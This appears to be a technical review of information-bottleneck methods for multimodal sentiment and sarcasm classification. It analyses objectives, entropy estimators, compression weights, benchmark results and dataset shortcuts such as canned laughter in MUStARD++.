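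For sentiment analysis, ITHP takes its text features from DeBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT. On CMU-MOSI it reached an Acc2 of 88.7 and an MAE of 0.643, while the human benchmark was 85.7 and 0.710. On CMU-MOSEI it had the best Acc2 in the comparison (87.3), but its MAE of 0.564 was worse than the 0.526 of an older BERT-based model. The sentiment version also has residual connections, which let features skip a stage of processing. If these connections carry text features around the latent states, the compression terms no longer limit what reaches the prediction.

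### The Double Information Bottleneck

Huang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multimodal Sentiment Analysis via Double Information Bottleneck*, keep all three modalities as inputs and use the label to define relevance at both stages. The first stage compresses the features Eₘ of each modality m into Zₘ, rewarding information in Zₘ about the clip's overall label.

In the fusion step that follows, a few learnable vectors collect information from all three modalities by attention and pass it back to each, much like the attention bottlenecks of Nagrani and colleagues. Only the updated text representation, Z, goes on to the second stage, so audio and video influence the prediction only through what those vectors added to the text. The second stage compresses Z into a final representation, Z̃, again rewarding information about the label.

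With β as the compression weight, the two stages maximise

Σₘ [I(Zₘ;Y) − β·I(Eₘ;Zₘ)] and I(Z̃;Y) − β·I(Z;Z̃),

and training adds them together. The label terms are ordinary prediction errors. The compression terms do not use the KL bound. Huang and colleagues estimate them directly from each training batch with a low-rank Rényi entropy.

### Estimating compression from a batch

Rényi entropy is a family of uncertainty measures with a parameter a, and it approaches Shannon entropy as a approaches 1. The version that Huang and colleagues use needs no probability distribution, only a table of similarities:

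1. For a batch of n clips, compute the similarity of every pair of representations with a Gaussian kernel, which gives 1 for identical vectors and nearly 0 for distant ones.
2. Scale the resulting n × n matrix so that its diagonal sums to one. Its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ then also sum to one, like probabilities.
3. Compute the entropy H = 1/(1 − a) · log₂ Σ λᵢᵃ.
4. For the joint entropy of two representations, multiply their matrices entry by entry, rescale, and repeat step 3.
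5. Estimate mutual information as H(E) + H(Z) − H(E,Z).

If four clips have very different inputs, the input matrix has four eigenvalues of 1/4, so H(E) is 2 bits. If Z merges the clips into two pairs, its eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, so H(Z) is 1 bit. The joint matrix looks like the input matrix and also has an entropy of 2 bits. The estimate, H(E) + H(Z) − H(E, Z), is therefore 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 bit. This is correct because Z records only which of the two pairs a clip belongs to.

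The low-rank version keeps the k largest eigenvalues and replaces each of the others with their average. Huang and colleagues use k = 10 and a = 1.9. They argue that the large eigenvalues capture the main patterns in the data while the small ones mostly reflect noise. Averaging the small ones makes the estimate steadier but doesn't change the representation being measured. The main patterns are those that separate clips most clearly, and they could reflect the speaker or the laugh track as easily as the sentiment.

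This estimate avoids the standard-normal assumption that makes the KL term loose, but unlike the KL term, it is not an upper bound on the Shannon information I(X;Z). It also cannot exceed log₂ n bits for a batch of n clips. With batches of 32 clips the limit is five bits, so the penalty cannot distinguish a representation that stores five bits from one that stores five hundred.

Huang and colleagues put the multiplier on the label term in their formulas, yet they set it between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. As written, this amounts to a compression weight of at least 10,000, at which the exact objective keeps nothing, so the code presumably applies the multiplier to the compression term instead. In that case, each penalty adds at most 5 × 10⁻⁵ to the loss on CMU-MOSI and is as unlikely to remove useful information as the lightest weights tried with MIB.

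### Clean and noisy results

Huang and colleagues use BERT, exclude neutral clips, and report averages over five runs. On CMU-MOSI, their model had an Acc2 of 85.6 and an MAE of 0.715, against 85.1 and 0.728 for their re-run of MIB. On CMU-MOSEI, its Acc2 was 86.0, above MIB's 84.4 but slightly below PS-Mixer's 86.1. It scored highest on CH-SIMS, a Chinese video dataset (81.4 against 80.3 for the next best), and on a set of tweets with images (76.1 against 75.6).

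The CMU-MOSI gain over MIB is about three test clips. Huang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0003 for it, based on spreads of 0.09 and 0.20 points between runs. A spread of 0.09 is remarkably small, since one clip changes the score by 0.15 points and runs of the newer model described earlier imply a spread of about 0.8. Even if the spreads are right, the p-value covers only variation between training runs on one test set, so it does not establish that the gain would carry over to new clips.

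Their ablations test which parts matter.

| Version | MOSI F1 | MOSI MAE | MOSEI F1 | MOSEI MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 85.56 | 0.715 | 85.97 | 0.588 |
| No bottleneck objective on the modalities | 83.40 | 0.749 | 85.47 | 0.595 |
| No bottleneck objective after fusion | 84.03 | 0.734 | 85.15 | 0.594 |
| No bottleneck objective at either stage | 83.53 | 0.739 | 84.96 | 0.590 |
| Concatenation in place of attention fusion | 81.40 | 0.851 | 82.97 | 0.624 |

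Removing both objectives lowers F1 on CMU-MOSI by about two points, nearly the same as removing only the objective on the modalities. Each objective also includes a prediction term, so removing it may remove extra supervision along with the compression. The fusion step matters more than either objective. With concatenation, the two Rényi bottlenecks reach an F1 of only 81.4, while MIB reaches 85.1 with concatenation and the KL term. Most of the model's performance on clean data therefore seems to come from the narrow attention channel, which has no information penalty.

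For the noise test, Huang and colleagues perturbed 10% of the words and added Gaussian noise to the audio and video features. Their model's five metrics fell by an average of 0.36% on CMU-MOSI and 0.29% on CMU-MOSEI. MIB fell by 0.91% and 0.51%, and PS-Mixer by 8.27% and 1.22%. On CMU-MOSI, a 0.36% drop in Acc2 would be about two clips, and a 0.91% drop about five.

They added the same noise to the training, validation and test data, so the experiment measures how well a model learns from noisy data, not how well a model trained on clean clips handles unfamiliar noise. The average also includes MAE, for which lower is better. The published formula counts a rise in MAE as a negative decline, so unless the calculation reversed that sign, higher error would have made a model look more robust.

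### Comparison with stacked penalties

Both models can look like C-MIB, the version of MIB that stacks penalties, but they differ from it and from each other in what the second layer receives or in what counts as relevant.

| Model | First layer compresses | Second layer compresses | Relevance | Compression term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-MIB | each modality | the fused vector | the label | KL bound |
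| Double Information Bottleneck | each modality | text updated by attention fusion | the label | low-rank Rényi estimate |
| ITHP | the prime modality | the first latent state | X₁, then X₂ | KL bound |

The Double Information Bottleneck differs from C-MIB in how it fuses the modalities and measures compression, but the exact objectives of the two methods discard the same kinds of information. Both can keep information about a clash between words and tone because they fuse the modalities before the second layer.

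ITHP, by contrast, never fuses the modalities, and its second layer can only narrow what the first one kept. *Divide and Conquer* (2026), a paper on sentiment analysis, criticizes existing models for applying variational bottlenecks separately without coordinating them. ITHP does coordinate its layers, since B₁ depends on B₀, but only in one direction, and it excludes two of the three modalities from the prediction.

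### The same text encoder for every model

In their sentiment results, Xiao and colleagues compared ITHP using DeBERTa (88.7) with MIB using BERT (85.3), so the 3.4-point gap combines the effects of the bottleneck and the text encoder. Jiang and colleagues re-ran ITHP and the three MIB versions, all with DeBERTa.

| Model | MOSI Acc2, with neutral | MOSI Acc2, without neutral | MOSI MAE | MOSEI Acc2, with neutral | MOSEI Acc2, without neutral | MOSEI MAE |
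|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-MIB | 86.3 | 87.6 | 0.646 | 83.0 | 86.5 | 0.528 |
| L-MIB | 86.3 | 88.2 | 0.636 | 84.0 | 86.8 | 0.542 |
| C-MIB | 85.4 | 87.2 | 0.650 | 83.7 | 86.6 | 0.526 |
| ITHP | 86.1 | 88.2 | 0.654 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 0.556 |

On CMU-MOSI, ITHP's Acc2 is 0.2 points below that of E-MIB and L-MIB when neutral clips are included, a difference of one or two clips, and it ties with L-MIB when they are excluded. On CMU-MOSEI, where the larger test set separates the models better, ITHP has the lowest Acc2 with or without neutral clips and the highest MAE, but also the highest correlation with the annotated scores of the four models (0.781). C-MIB, which has two layers, doesn't consistently beat the single-layer versions either.

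Mai, who led the work on MIB, also co-authored the re-run, and developers usually tune their own models better than others do. In the re-run, ITHP scored 88.2 on CMU-MOSI, against 88.7 in its own paper, and 86.2 on CMU-MOSEI, against 87.3. Even with those higher scores, ITHP would lead L-MIB by only half a point on each dataset.

An earlier version of the ITHP paper, *Neuro-Inspired Hierarchical Multimodal Learning* (2023), includes the missing half of the comparison. Xiao and colleagues also trained ITHP with BERT and tested both text encoders without audio or video. The table combines their CMU-MOSI scores with those for two of the MIB versions. MMIM trains its fused representation to share information with each modality, and MAG uses audio and video to adjust a text encoder's internal vectors.

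| Model | Acc2 with BERT | Acc2 with DeBERTa | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder alone | 83.5 | 84.7 | 1.2 |
| MMIM | 84.1 | 85.8 | 1.7 |
| MAG | 84.2 | 86.1 | 1.9 |
| C-MIB | 85.2 | 87.2 | 2.0 |
| L-MIB | 84.6 | 88.2 | 3.6 |
| ITHP | 85.3 | 88.7 | 3.4 |

With BERT, ITHP and E-MIB both score 85.3. ITHP leads MIB only when the two use different text encoders. The encoder alone does not explain ITHP's score, since DeBERTa without audio or video reaches 84.7, four points below ITHP with DeBERTa. But L-MIB, which has one layer of compression, gains as much from DeBERTa as ITHP does, so the gain from the better encoder does not require a second layer.

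Jiang and colleagues also trained ITHP on subsets of the modalities, which tests the second layer more directly. The full model has two latent states, while a version with two modalities should have one, as in the original design. The Acc2 figures include neutral clips.

| Modalities in training | MOSI Acc2 | MOSI MAE | MOSEI Acc2 | MOSEI MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 85.3 | 0.726 | 76.6 | 0.553 |
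| Text and audio | 84.8 | 0.656 | 85.4 | 0.522 |
| Text and video | 85.4 | 0.695 | 84.1 | 0.532 |
| All three | 86.1 | 0.654 | 82.3 | 0.556 |

On CMU-MOSI, the full model gets about five more clips right than the best two-modality version, and its MAE is nearly the same as that of the text-and-audio version. On CMU-MOSEI, the full model is worse than both two-modality versions on Acc2 and MAE. Its Acc2 is 3.1 points (about 140 clips) below that of the text-and-audio version, and is still the lowest of the three when neutral clips are excluded. For sentiment, the text encoder and the first layer's extra training target account for nearly all of ITHP's gains. The evidence for the second layer comes from MUStARD.

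## Setting the strength of compression for each modality

ITHP gives each of its two layers its own compression weight, which Xiao and colleagues chose by trying 36 combinations. Most fusion models use a single weight, β, for all modalities, also found by trial. If β is too small, noise and other superfluous information stay in the representation, but raising it too far also removes information that predicts the label.

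*Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (2019) proves that an empty representation is optimal for any dataset when the compression weight β is 1 or more. Noisy labels lower this threshold. If annotators randomly flip 20% of the labels in a balanced two-class dataset, an encoder can gain at most (1 − 2 × 0.2)² = 0.36 bits about the label for each bit it stores, so the optimal encoder under the exact objective stores nothing once β exceeds 0.36.

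### Losing a weak modality

Modalities differ in how much label information they provide per bit, so a β that suits one can remove useful information from another. Suppose half of all clips are sarcastic. In nine clips out of ten, the words determine the label and the tone of voice is random. In the tenth, the words are ambiguous and the tone determines the label. Storing the tone takes 1 bit per clip and adds 0.1 bits of information about the label, so the exact objective discards it once β exceeds 0.1. The words take 1.37 bits and provide 0.9, so they are kept at much higher values of β. At β = 0.2, the best encoder keeps the words and drops the tone, and accuracy falls from 100% to 95%. Lowering β to 0.05 for the voice alone would preserve the tone.

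The Optimal Multimodal Information Bottleneck (OMIB) of Wu and colleagues varies the penalty between modalities and gives a formula for the largest safe β.

### How OMIB adjusts the penalty

Wu and colleagues divide the information in two modalities, X₁ and X₂, into six parts. Three are relevant to the label, one shared by both modalities and one specific to each. The other three are superfluous and divide the same way. The ideal fused representation Z contains all the relevant parts and none of the superfluous ones.

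Training has two phases:

1. During warm-up, a separate encoder for each modality learns to predict the label. Its prediction head also receives random noise, which is meant to force the encoder to produce a strong signal.
2. During main training, the model turns each encoder's output into a Gaussian, samples a compressed Z₁ and Z₂, and combines them by attention into Z. A decoder predicts the label from Z. Z also replaces the noise in the single-modality heads, so each head now predicts from its own modality and Z together.

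The loss for the fused prediction is

−log q(y|Z) + β·(KL₁ + r·KL₂),

where KL₁ and KL₂ are the usual KL penalties on Z₁ and Z₂. The single-modality prediction errors are added to it.

The weight r depends on how much label information each modality still has that Z lacks. To estimate this, the model measures how much the prediction changes when a head sees the modality as well as Z. If ρ is the leftover information in modality 2 divided by that in modality 1, then r = 1 − tanh(ln ρ), which simplifies to 2/(1 + ρ²) and always lies between 0 and 2. The weight is 1 when the two modalities have equal information left, 0.4 when modality 2 has twice as much as modality 1, and 1.6 when it has half as much.

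In the tone example, modality 1 is the words and modality 2 is the voice. While Z contains the words but not the tone, the words have no more information to add, so ρ is very large and r is close to zero. The penalty on the voice is then almost zero, and the model can keep the tone at β = 0.2.

But the formula adjusts only the penalty on the second modality. If the voice is modality 1, ρ is zero and r rises to 2, which doubles the penalty on the words and leaves the penalty on the voice at 0.2. The exact objective still discards the tone. Whether OMIB keeps the information in a weak modality can therefore depend on the order in which the designer lists the modalities.

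The estimate of ρ also has a weakness. Wu and colleagues' derivation needs the ratio of two averages, but their formula averages the ratios for each clip. If the leftovers on two clips are 0.1 and 0.1 for modality 2, and 0.001 and 0.199 for modality 1, the averages are equal and r should be 1. But the average of the two ratios is about 50, which makes r less than 0.001. A single clip on which modality 1 has almost nothing to add can therefore remove nearly all of the penalty on modality 2.

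### The upper limit on β

The limit comes from asking when a missing piece of relevant information is worth adding to Z. Suppose the piece holds h nats and both modalities contain it. Adding it raises the penalty by β(1 + r)h. The proof measures the benefit with a normalised quantity, I(Z;Y)/H(Z,Y), which rises by h/H(Z,Y). Since H(Z,Y) cannot exceed the total information in the two modalities, adding the piece always pays if β is below 1/((1 + r)·H(X₁,X₂)). Setting r to its maximum of 2 gives

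β ≤ 1 / (3·(H(X₁) + H(X₂) − I(X₁;X₂))).

If each modality has an entropy of 10 nats and they share 4, the total is 16 nats and the upper limit is 1/48, or about 0.021. Wu and colleagues also suggest a lower limit, to speed up training, that doesn't subtract the shared information. Here it is 1/60, or about 0.017, which leaves a narrow range. With three modalities, the factor of 3 in the formula becomes 5.

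Wen and colleagues note in their survey that the proof replaces mutual information with this normalised version in the relevance term. OMIB's training loss still uses ordinary mutual information, I(Z;Y). With that term, the missing piece would add h nats, so under the same assumptions it would be worth adding at any β up to 1/3, which is 16 times the limit in the example.

The normalised term also makes the limit depend on the unit of measurement, because the term is a pure ratio while the penalty is an amount of information. Expressing the same 16 nats as 23.1 bits lowers the limit from 0.021 to 0.014. In the training loss, β weights one amount of information against another, so its true threshold cannot depend on the unit.

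### Synthetic tests

Wu and colleagues first tested OMIB on artificial data where they knew which features were relevant. In the imbalanced dataset, SIM-I, 200 relevant features appear in both modalities, 500 only in the first and 100 only in the second. The label depends on which side of a random plane these 800 features fall on. Each modality also contains random features unrelated to the label. The dataset has 9,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples.

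| What the classifier receives | SIM-I (imbalanced) | SIM-III (balanced) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared relevant features | 0.707 | 0.686 |
| Modality-specific relevant features | 0.737 | 0.744 |
| Everything in both modalities | 0.858 | 0.866 |
| OMIB's representation | 0.892 | 0.890 |
| All relevant features and nothing else | 0.909 | 0.908 |

On SIM-I, OMIB closed two-thirds of the gap between using all features and using only the relevant ones. This is good evidence that OMIB can filter out noise that is independent of the label. The test doesn't show whether OMIB reduces reliance on shortcuts, because none of the irrelevant features predicts the label in training.

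They then raised β from 10⁻⁶ to 10. On all three synthetic datasets, accuracy peaked with β near or below the limit and fell rapidly beyond it. Any bottleneck loses accuracy under a heavy enough penalty, so the interesting result is that the fall began near the predicted limit. But all three datasets have 800 relevant features and the same construction, so they provide little evidence that the limit moves correctly when the entropies change.

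### Emotion and sentiment

On CREMA-D, OMIB reached 63.6% accuracy, compared with 61.4% for E-MIB, the best earlier bottleneck method.

| Version | CREMA-D accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full OMIB | 63.6 |
| Without r (equal penalties) | 62.2 |
| Concatenation in place of attention | 61.5 |
| Without warm-up | 60.3 |
| Concatenation in place of the whole fusion block | 59.5 |
| Concatenation baseline | 53.2 |

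The test set has 744 clips, so the standard error of a single score is about 1.8 points. The adaptive weight r accounts for 1.4 points, or about ten clips, and the lead over E-MIB is about 16 clips. The paper doesn't report how much scores vary across repeated runs, so either gain could be due to chance. Replacing the whole fusion block, including its penalties, still left accuracy 6.3 points above the concatenation baseline, so more than half of OMIB's lead over that baseline doesn't depend on the bottleneck.

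On CMU-MOSI, OMIB had an Acc2 of 86.9, against 85.3 for E-MIB, a difference of about 11 clips. Acc7 was the same (48.6) and the MAE almost the same (0.709 against 0.711). The adaptive penalty may have helped the model tell positive from negative sentiment, but it did little to make the predicted scores more accurate.

### Other remedies for modality imbalance

The CREMA-D baseline was also weak. *Adaptive Redundancy Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Refinement* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used training and test sets of the same sizes as OMIB's and the same type of image network, ResNet-18. Its plain concatenation model reached 66.5%, higher than OMIB. The training details and possibly the random splits differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the 13-point gap between the two concatenation baselines is larger than OMIB's gain over its own baseline.

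Yang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to audio being more predictive early in training. Audio quickly reduces the loss, leaving too little error to teach the video encoder much. After joint training, the audio branch alone was 58.3% accurate and the video branch 38.9%. Adding a separate prediction loss for each modality raised video to 57.3% and the combined model to 70.7%. L-MIB and OMIB both include such losses, so some of the apparent benefit of compression may come from the extra supervision.

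RedReg restrains the dominant modality late in training, when that modality's predictions have stopped improving but its representation remains sensitive to small changes in the input. Compressing at that point could destroy cues that only the dominant modality has, so RedReg acts only if the audio and video features are also similar, a sign that they carry shared content. It then pulls the dominant encoder's weights towards a slowly updated copy of themselves, but only in directions that leave the prediction loss unchanged to first order.

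RedReg reached 77.7% with the separate losses and 73.9% without them. Removing the similarity check as well lowered the result to 71.4%, which fits the concern about modality-specific cues. The method is inspired by the information bottleneck but doesn't penalise I(X;Z). It uses a sensitivity score as a proxy for it, and doubling every value in a representation would quadruple the score without adding any information.

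*Beyond Forced Modality Balance* (2026) warns that making modalities contribute equally can lead a model to use a low-information modality to fit the errors the better one leaves, which adds interference. It proposes a budget for each modality based on how much task-relevant information that modality can reliably provide, with adjustments for individual samples. These adjustments matter when a dark scene weakens the video or a noisy room weakens the audio, which OMIB's r does not capture because it is an average over clips. *MSCR* (2026) describes another bottleneck method, IBML, which adapts how much complementary information each modality keeps.

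### Where the guarantee fails

Wu and colleagues prove that OMIB can reach the ideal representation if β stays below the limit. The proof assumes that all information is either wholly relevant or wholly superfluous. Wen and colleagues call this idealised, and most real cues are only partly relevant. In the tone example, the tone is a single bit that matters in a tenth of the clips. The two modalities contain 1.64 nats in total, so the limit is 0.203, but with equal penalties the exact objective drops the tone at any β above 0.1. The limit can therefore be too loose when the proof's assumptions fail, although it is stricter than necessary when they hold.

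The proof also does not hold when the label depends only on whether the words and tone clash. It assumes that adding each missing piece to Z increases Z's information about the label by that piece's full entropy, but here the words add nothing until Z contains the tone, and vice versa.

The proof also treats the label as containing all the relevant information. In SIM-I, 800 continuous features determine a yes-or-no label, which carries at most one bit. By the standard definition, nearly all the information in those features is superfluous, and a minimal sufficient representation would store only the label. The "ideal" features in the synthetic test therefore differ from the representation an exact bottleneck would produce.

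Estimating the entropies is also a problem. Wu and colleagues use MINE to compute H(X) as the mutual information between X and itself, which is infinite for continuous features. A MINE critic can raise its estimate without limit by giving identical pairs higher and higher scores, as long as the shuffled batch contains no identical pairs. The estimated entropy may then depend mostly on when training stops.

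More careful estimation wouldn't solve this. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that, without assumptions about the distribution, no method can reliably give a lower bound on mutual information above about 2 ln N + 5 nats from N samples. For the type of bound that MINE uses, the limit is ln N. The paper also identifies an error in the original proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples.

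CREMA-D has 6,698 training clips, so ln N is 8.8 nats. If the estimates for both modalities were at that ceiling, OMIB's limit would be between 0.019 and 0.038, depending on how much information the modalities appeared to share. If each modality actually held 100 nats and they shared none, the formula should give 0.0017. Underestimating the information therefore makes the limit too high.

Even with perfect estimates, OMIB's guarantee would not protect against shortcuts. Canned laughter predicts the label in training, so it counts as relevant information that OMIB is guaranteed to keep. The adaptive weight r can also favour it. In the earlier example, laughter carried 0.714 bits about the label and the genuine text cue carried 0.278. If text is modality 1 and audio is modality 2, then ρ is 2.57 and r is 0.26 while Z is still empty, so the penalty on audio starts at about a quarter of the penalty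 on text. OMIB's limit on the compression weight is 0.27 in this example. Once Z contains the laughter cue, the exact objective drops the text cue at any weight above 0.072, and r cannot reduce the penalty on text. At the limit, the model would therefore rely on laughter alone.

### When the input determines the label

In many datasets, β has much less control over compression than its name suggests. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, study the case in which each input has exactly one correct label. I(Z;Y) can then exceed neither I(X;Z) nor H(Y), so

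I(Z;Y) − β·I(X;Z) ≤ (1 − β)·H(Y).

A representation that stores only the label reaches this bound for every β between 0 and 1, so changing β from 0.001 to 0.9 does not move the optimum. If the input almost determines the label, the optima for different values of β are still close together.

Sarcasm is often ambiguous, but training data usually fit the deterministic case because each clip appears once with one label, so the clip determines the label within the training set. The exact solution for that set can be a lookup table of labels, and the penalty on I(X;Z) cannot prevent this memorisation.

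Kolchinsky and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits at many values of β and found only three kinds of solution. With no penalty, the representation kept about 8 nats of information. With a moderate penalty, it kept the identity of the digit and little else, and with a heavy penalty, it kept nothing. In theory, the collapse to nothing should happen at β = 1, but it happened at about 0.45, which they attribute to practical factors such as imperfect optimisation and estimation. The flat stretch between 10⁻⁶ and 0.1 in the β sweep by Mai and colleagues fits the same pattern, though a penalty too weak to matter would also produce it.

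Kolchinsky and colleagues square the penalty for finer control, maximising I(Z;Y) − β·I(X;Z)². Each additional nat adds more to the penalty than the last, and when the input fully determines the label, the best representation keeps 1/(2β) nats, up to H(Y). On digits, the number of clusters in the representation fell from ten at β = 0.05 to six at 0.2, three at 0.5 and one at 2.

The compression strength β controls how much information a representation keeps, but not which information. In one run with three clusters, the digits 1 and 7 each had their own cluster and the other eight digits shared the third. Other runs at the same β grouped the digits differently. Some optimal solutions also compress by forgetting at random. For a balanced yes-or-no label, a representation that copies the label on a random 70% of clips and is blank on the rest holds 0.7 bits about the input and 0.7 bits about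 the label, which is as good as the objective allows. A lower I(X;Z) therefore need not mean that a model has found a more general concept.

### Reading β as an amount of information

The thresholds so far assume a penalty on exact mutual information, but training penalizes a KL term, whose size depends on how the encoder represents the information. The same yes-or-no cue can have a KL of 1.18 bits in one Gaussian code and 5.49 bits in another, so its penalty at the same β can differ by a factor of more than four. Training can move toward a code with a lower KL, but it is not guaranteed to reach the lowest.

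OMIB's stated objective penalises what the fused Z retains about each modality, but its loss penalises Z₁ and Z₂ before fusion. Suppose the words and tone are independent and Z stores only whether they clash. Z then has no information about either modality on its own, so the penalty in the stated objective is zero at any β. The loss penalises at least two bits, one in each modality, when r is 1. For this kind of sarcasm, the penalty in training is far larger than the theory behind the limit implies.

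With sentiment scores, β has an informational meaning only if the designer fixes a noise level for the decoder. Dividing every CMU-MOSI score by three would divide the squared prediction error by nine, so the same KL penalty would count nine times as much relative to the error. OMIB's limit on β would stay the same because it depends only on the entropies of the inputs.

Each modality's KL value is more informative than β because it is an upper bound on the information the representation retains. A modality with a KL term of 0.1 nats can give the classifier almost no information, while one with a KL term of 50 nats might retain a great deal or very little.

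## The conditional bottleneck and sarcasm data with shortcuts removed

If canned laughter predicts the label well in training, OMIB and the other label-based bottlenecks tend to keep it. Another option is to remove it from the data. In *Conditional Information Bottleneck for Multimodal Fusion*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in MUStARD++ and built a version of the dataset without them. They also proposed a new objective that rewards what one modality adds to another. (They are a different team from the one behind *IBMA*.) They scored several older bottleneck models on both versions of the data, so their results bear directly on whether a bottleneck reduces reliance on spurious cues.

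### Three shortcuts in MUStARD++

Canned laughter often follows the sarcastic lines in MUStARD++ and rarely follows the others. To measure the effect of this, Wang and colleagues used SpeechPrompt v2, a pretrained speech model that takes only audio as input. Its accuracy was 78.3% on the original clips and 63.0% on clips without the laughter. The F1 score for the sarcastic class fell from 73.5 to 43.6.

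Counts reconstructed from the published recall and F1 figures are consistent with a model that flagged 72 of 124 sarcastic clips when the clips included laughter and 34 of 122, about half as many, when the laughter was removed. In both cases, the figures fit a model that raised no false alarms. Perfect precision on the cleaned clips is odd for a model that is supposed to judge tone, and one possible reason is that some laughter remains under the words.

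Other researchers already knew about the problem. Ray and colleagues ran a vocal-separation step on the MUStARD++ audio because it contained background noise and canned laughter. *Multi-modal Sarcasm Detection and Humor Classification in Code-mixed Conversations* (2021), which uses dialogue that mixes Hindi and English, suppressed the frequency bands of audience laughter so that models would not overfit to it. According to Wang and colleagues, most sarcasm studies ignore the problem.

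The next shortcut is the speaker. A chi-square test compared each character's counts of sarcastic and sincere lines with the counts expected if character and sarcasm were unrelated. The statistic was 166.7 (p = 3.9 × 10⁻²⁷), so the association is very unlikely to be due to chance. Assuming the test covered all 1,202 clips, however, this corresponds to a Cramér's V of only about 0.37, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one, or roughly 0.1 bits of information about the label. Ray and colleagues noticed that a few characters in each series make most of the sarcastic remarks, and their extension took 216 of its new sarcastic clips from four more seasons of *The Big Bang Theory*. Yet giving their best model the speaker's name raised its F1 only from 70.2 to 70.3.

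The last shortcut comes from the annotations. MUStARD++ labels each clip with an explicit emotion, which the speaker displays, and an implicit one, which the speaker means. The two labels differ in 99% of sarcastic clips and 5.3% of the others, so the correlation between differing labels and sarcasm (the phi coefficient) is 0.94. Calling a clip sarcastic whenever its labels differ would be right about 97% of the time, about 20 percentage points better than the best model in the comparison.

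Much of this pattern comes from how the annotators worked. Ray and colleagues reasoned that the implicit emotion in sarcasm must have the opposite polarity to a positive display, so "happy" and "neutral" seemed unlikely. No sarcastic clip has an implicit emotion of happiness, neutrality, excitement, surprise or fear. But 525 of the 601 sarcastic clips have one of those five as their explicit emotion, so their two labels cannot match. A model that receives these labels as input, or learns to predict them, is partly recovering the annotators' idea of sarcasm.

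### The cleaned dataset

To build the cleaned set, MUStARD++R, Wang and colleagues kept only the sarcasm labels. They then trimmed each clip to run from the first word of the line to the last, which removes any laughter that follows.

The cut is simple and easy to reproduce, but it isn't exact. It leaves in laughter that overlaps the words, and it removes whatever the speaker does after the line, such as a pause or a deadpan look, which may be evidence of sarcasm. A drop in performance on MUStARD++R may therefore come partly from losing real cues.

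Removing the speaker labels still leaves cues to who is speaking. The clips show the character's face and contain the character's voice, and the video features still come from an object-recognition network. Castro and colleagues suspected that features of this kind revealed the speaker. A test on unseen characters, like the *Friends* split that *MuVaC* uses, would control for this, but the main results of Wang and colleagues don't include one.

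For a model that takes only text, audio and video, deleting the speaker and emotion labels has no effect, so the two versions differ only in the trimming.

### Conditioning on another modality

The Multimodal Conditional Information Bottleneck (MCIB) works on pairs. One modality is primary, Xₚ, and another is auxiliary, Xₐ. An encoder compresses the primary modality into a latent state B by minimising

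I(Xₚ;B) − λ·I(B;Y|Xₐ).

The multiplier λ is on the prediction term, so the compression weight is β = 1/λ. The objective conditions the prediction term on the other modality. The name "conditional information bottleneck" also covers objectives that penalise I(X;Z|Y), which is conditioned on the label.

The chain rule gives a simpler way to read the reward:

I(B;Y|Xₐ) = I(B,Xₐ;Y) − I(Xₐ;Y).

The last term doesn't depend on B, so the objective favors a B that predicts the label well when combined with the auxiliary modality. In terms of partial information decomposition, it rewards information unique to Xₚ and synergy between Xₚ and Xₐ. Encoding evidence that Xₐ already contains uses bits without improving the prediction, so the encoder should drop it. This is nearly the reverse of the multi-view bottleneck, which keeps what two modalities share.

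Training uses the usual KL bound for the compression term, with a transformer as the encoder. For the prediction term, a decoder q receives both b and xₐ:

I(B;Y|Xₐ) ≥ H(Y|Xₐ) + average of log q(y|b,xₐ).

The loss drops the constant H(Y|Xₐ), which leaves ordinary cross-entropy. For one pair, it is

KL(p(b|xₚ) ‖ r(b)) − λ·log q(y|b,xₐ).

With the constant dropped, the cross-entropy can fall because the decoder gets better at using the auxiliary modality, even if B contributes nothing. A low loss is therefore not evidence that B adds information unless one also knows how well the auxiliary modality performs alone.

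With three modalities, Wang and colleagues run three pairs in parallel, so that each modality is primary once and auxiliary once. In their best arrangement, video has audio as its auxiliary, audio has text, and text has video. The model then concatenates the three latent states and predicts the label from them. The full loss is

Σₘ αₘ·[KLₘ − λₘ·log q(y|bₘ,xₐ)] + w·L_pred,

where L_pred is the error of the final prediction. (The paper calls its weight β, but w avoids confusion with the compression weight.) That makes seven weights in all, which Wang and colleagues searched at random between 1 and 64. A λ in that range means a compression weight between 1 and 0.016 within each pair, before counting the extra reward from the final prediction.

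### Which cues the conditional term rewards

Conditioning suits sarcasm that depends on a clash between words and tone. In L-MIB, storing the tone doesn't help until the model has also stored the words. In MCIB, the decoder for the audio–text pair reads the words directly, so storing the tone helps from the start. But the text latent has video as its auxiliary, and words plus face reveal nothing about a clash between words and tone. The final prediction uses only the three latent states, so it has access to the words only if L_pred is enough to make the model store them.

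No pair rewards evidence that appears in all three modalities, because the auxiliary always contains it too, so again only L_pred can preserve it. But if a cue appears in only one or two modalities, at least one pair has a primary modality that contains it and an auxiliary that doesn't. That pair rewards the cue to the extent that it predicts the label.

Most of the known shortcuts are of this kind. Speaker identity is in the face and the voice but mostly not in the words, so the objective for the audio–text pair rewards keeping it. Canned laughter is only in the audio.

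In the artificial laughter example, laughter still adds 0.770 − 0.278 = 0.492 bits about the label once the text is known. That is more than two-thirds of the 0.714 bits it gives on its own, so conditioning on text keeps most of the reward for using the shortcut.

The full loss makes the outcome worse for the text cue. Suppose all seven weights are 1 and the video contains nothing useful. Storing the laughter takes one bit and yields 0.492 bits of reward in its pair and 0.714 in the final prediction, a net gain of 0.21. Storing the text also takes one bit but yields only 0.278 in its pair and 0.278 in the final prediction, a net loss of 0.44. Storing both also gives a net loss. Under the exact objective, the best choice is therefore to keep the laughter and discard the text. If λ rises above about 3.4 while the other weights stay at 1, the model keeps both cues, but its final prediction follows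 the laughter whenever they disagree.

The rewards also depend on which modality in each pair is the auxiliary. If video were the auxiliary for audio and audio were the auxiliary for text, the reward for laughter within its pair would rise to 0.714 bits and the reward for text would fall to 0.056 bits.

### Scores with and without the shortcuts

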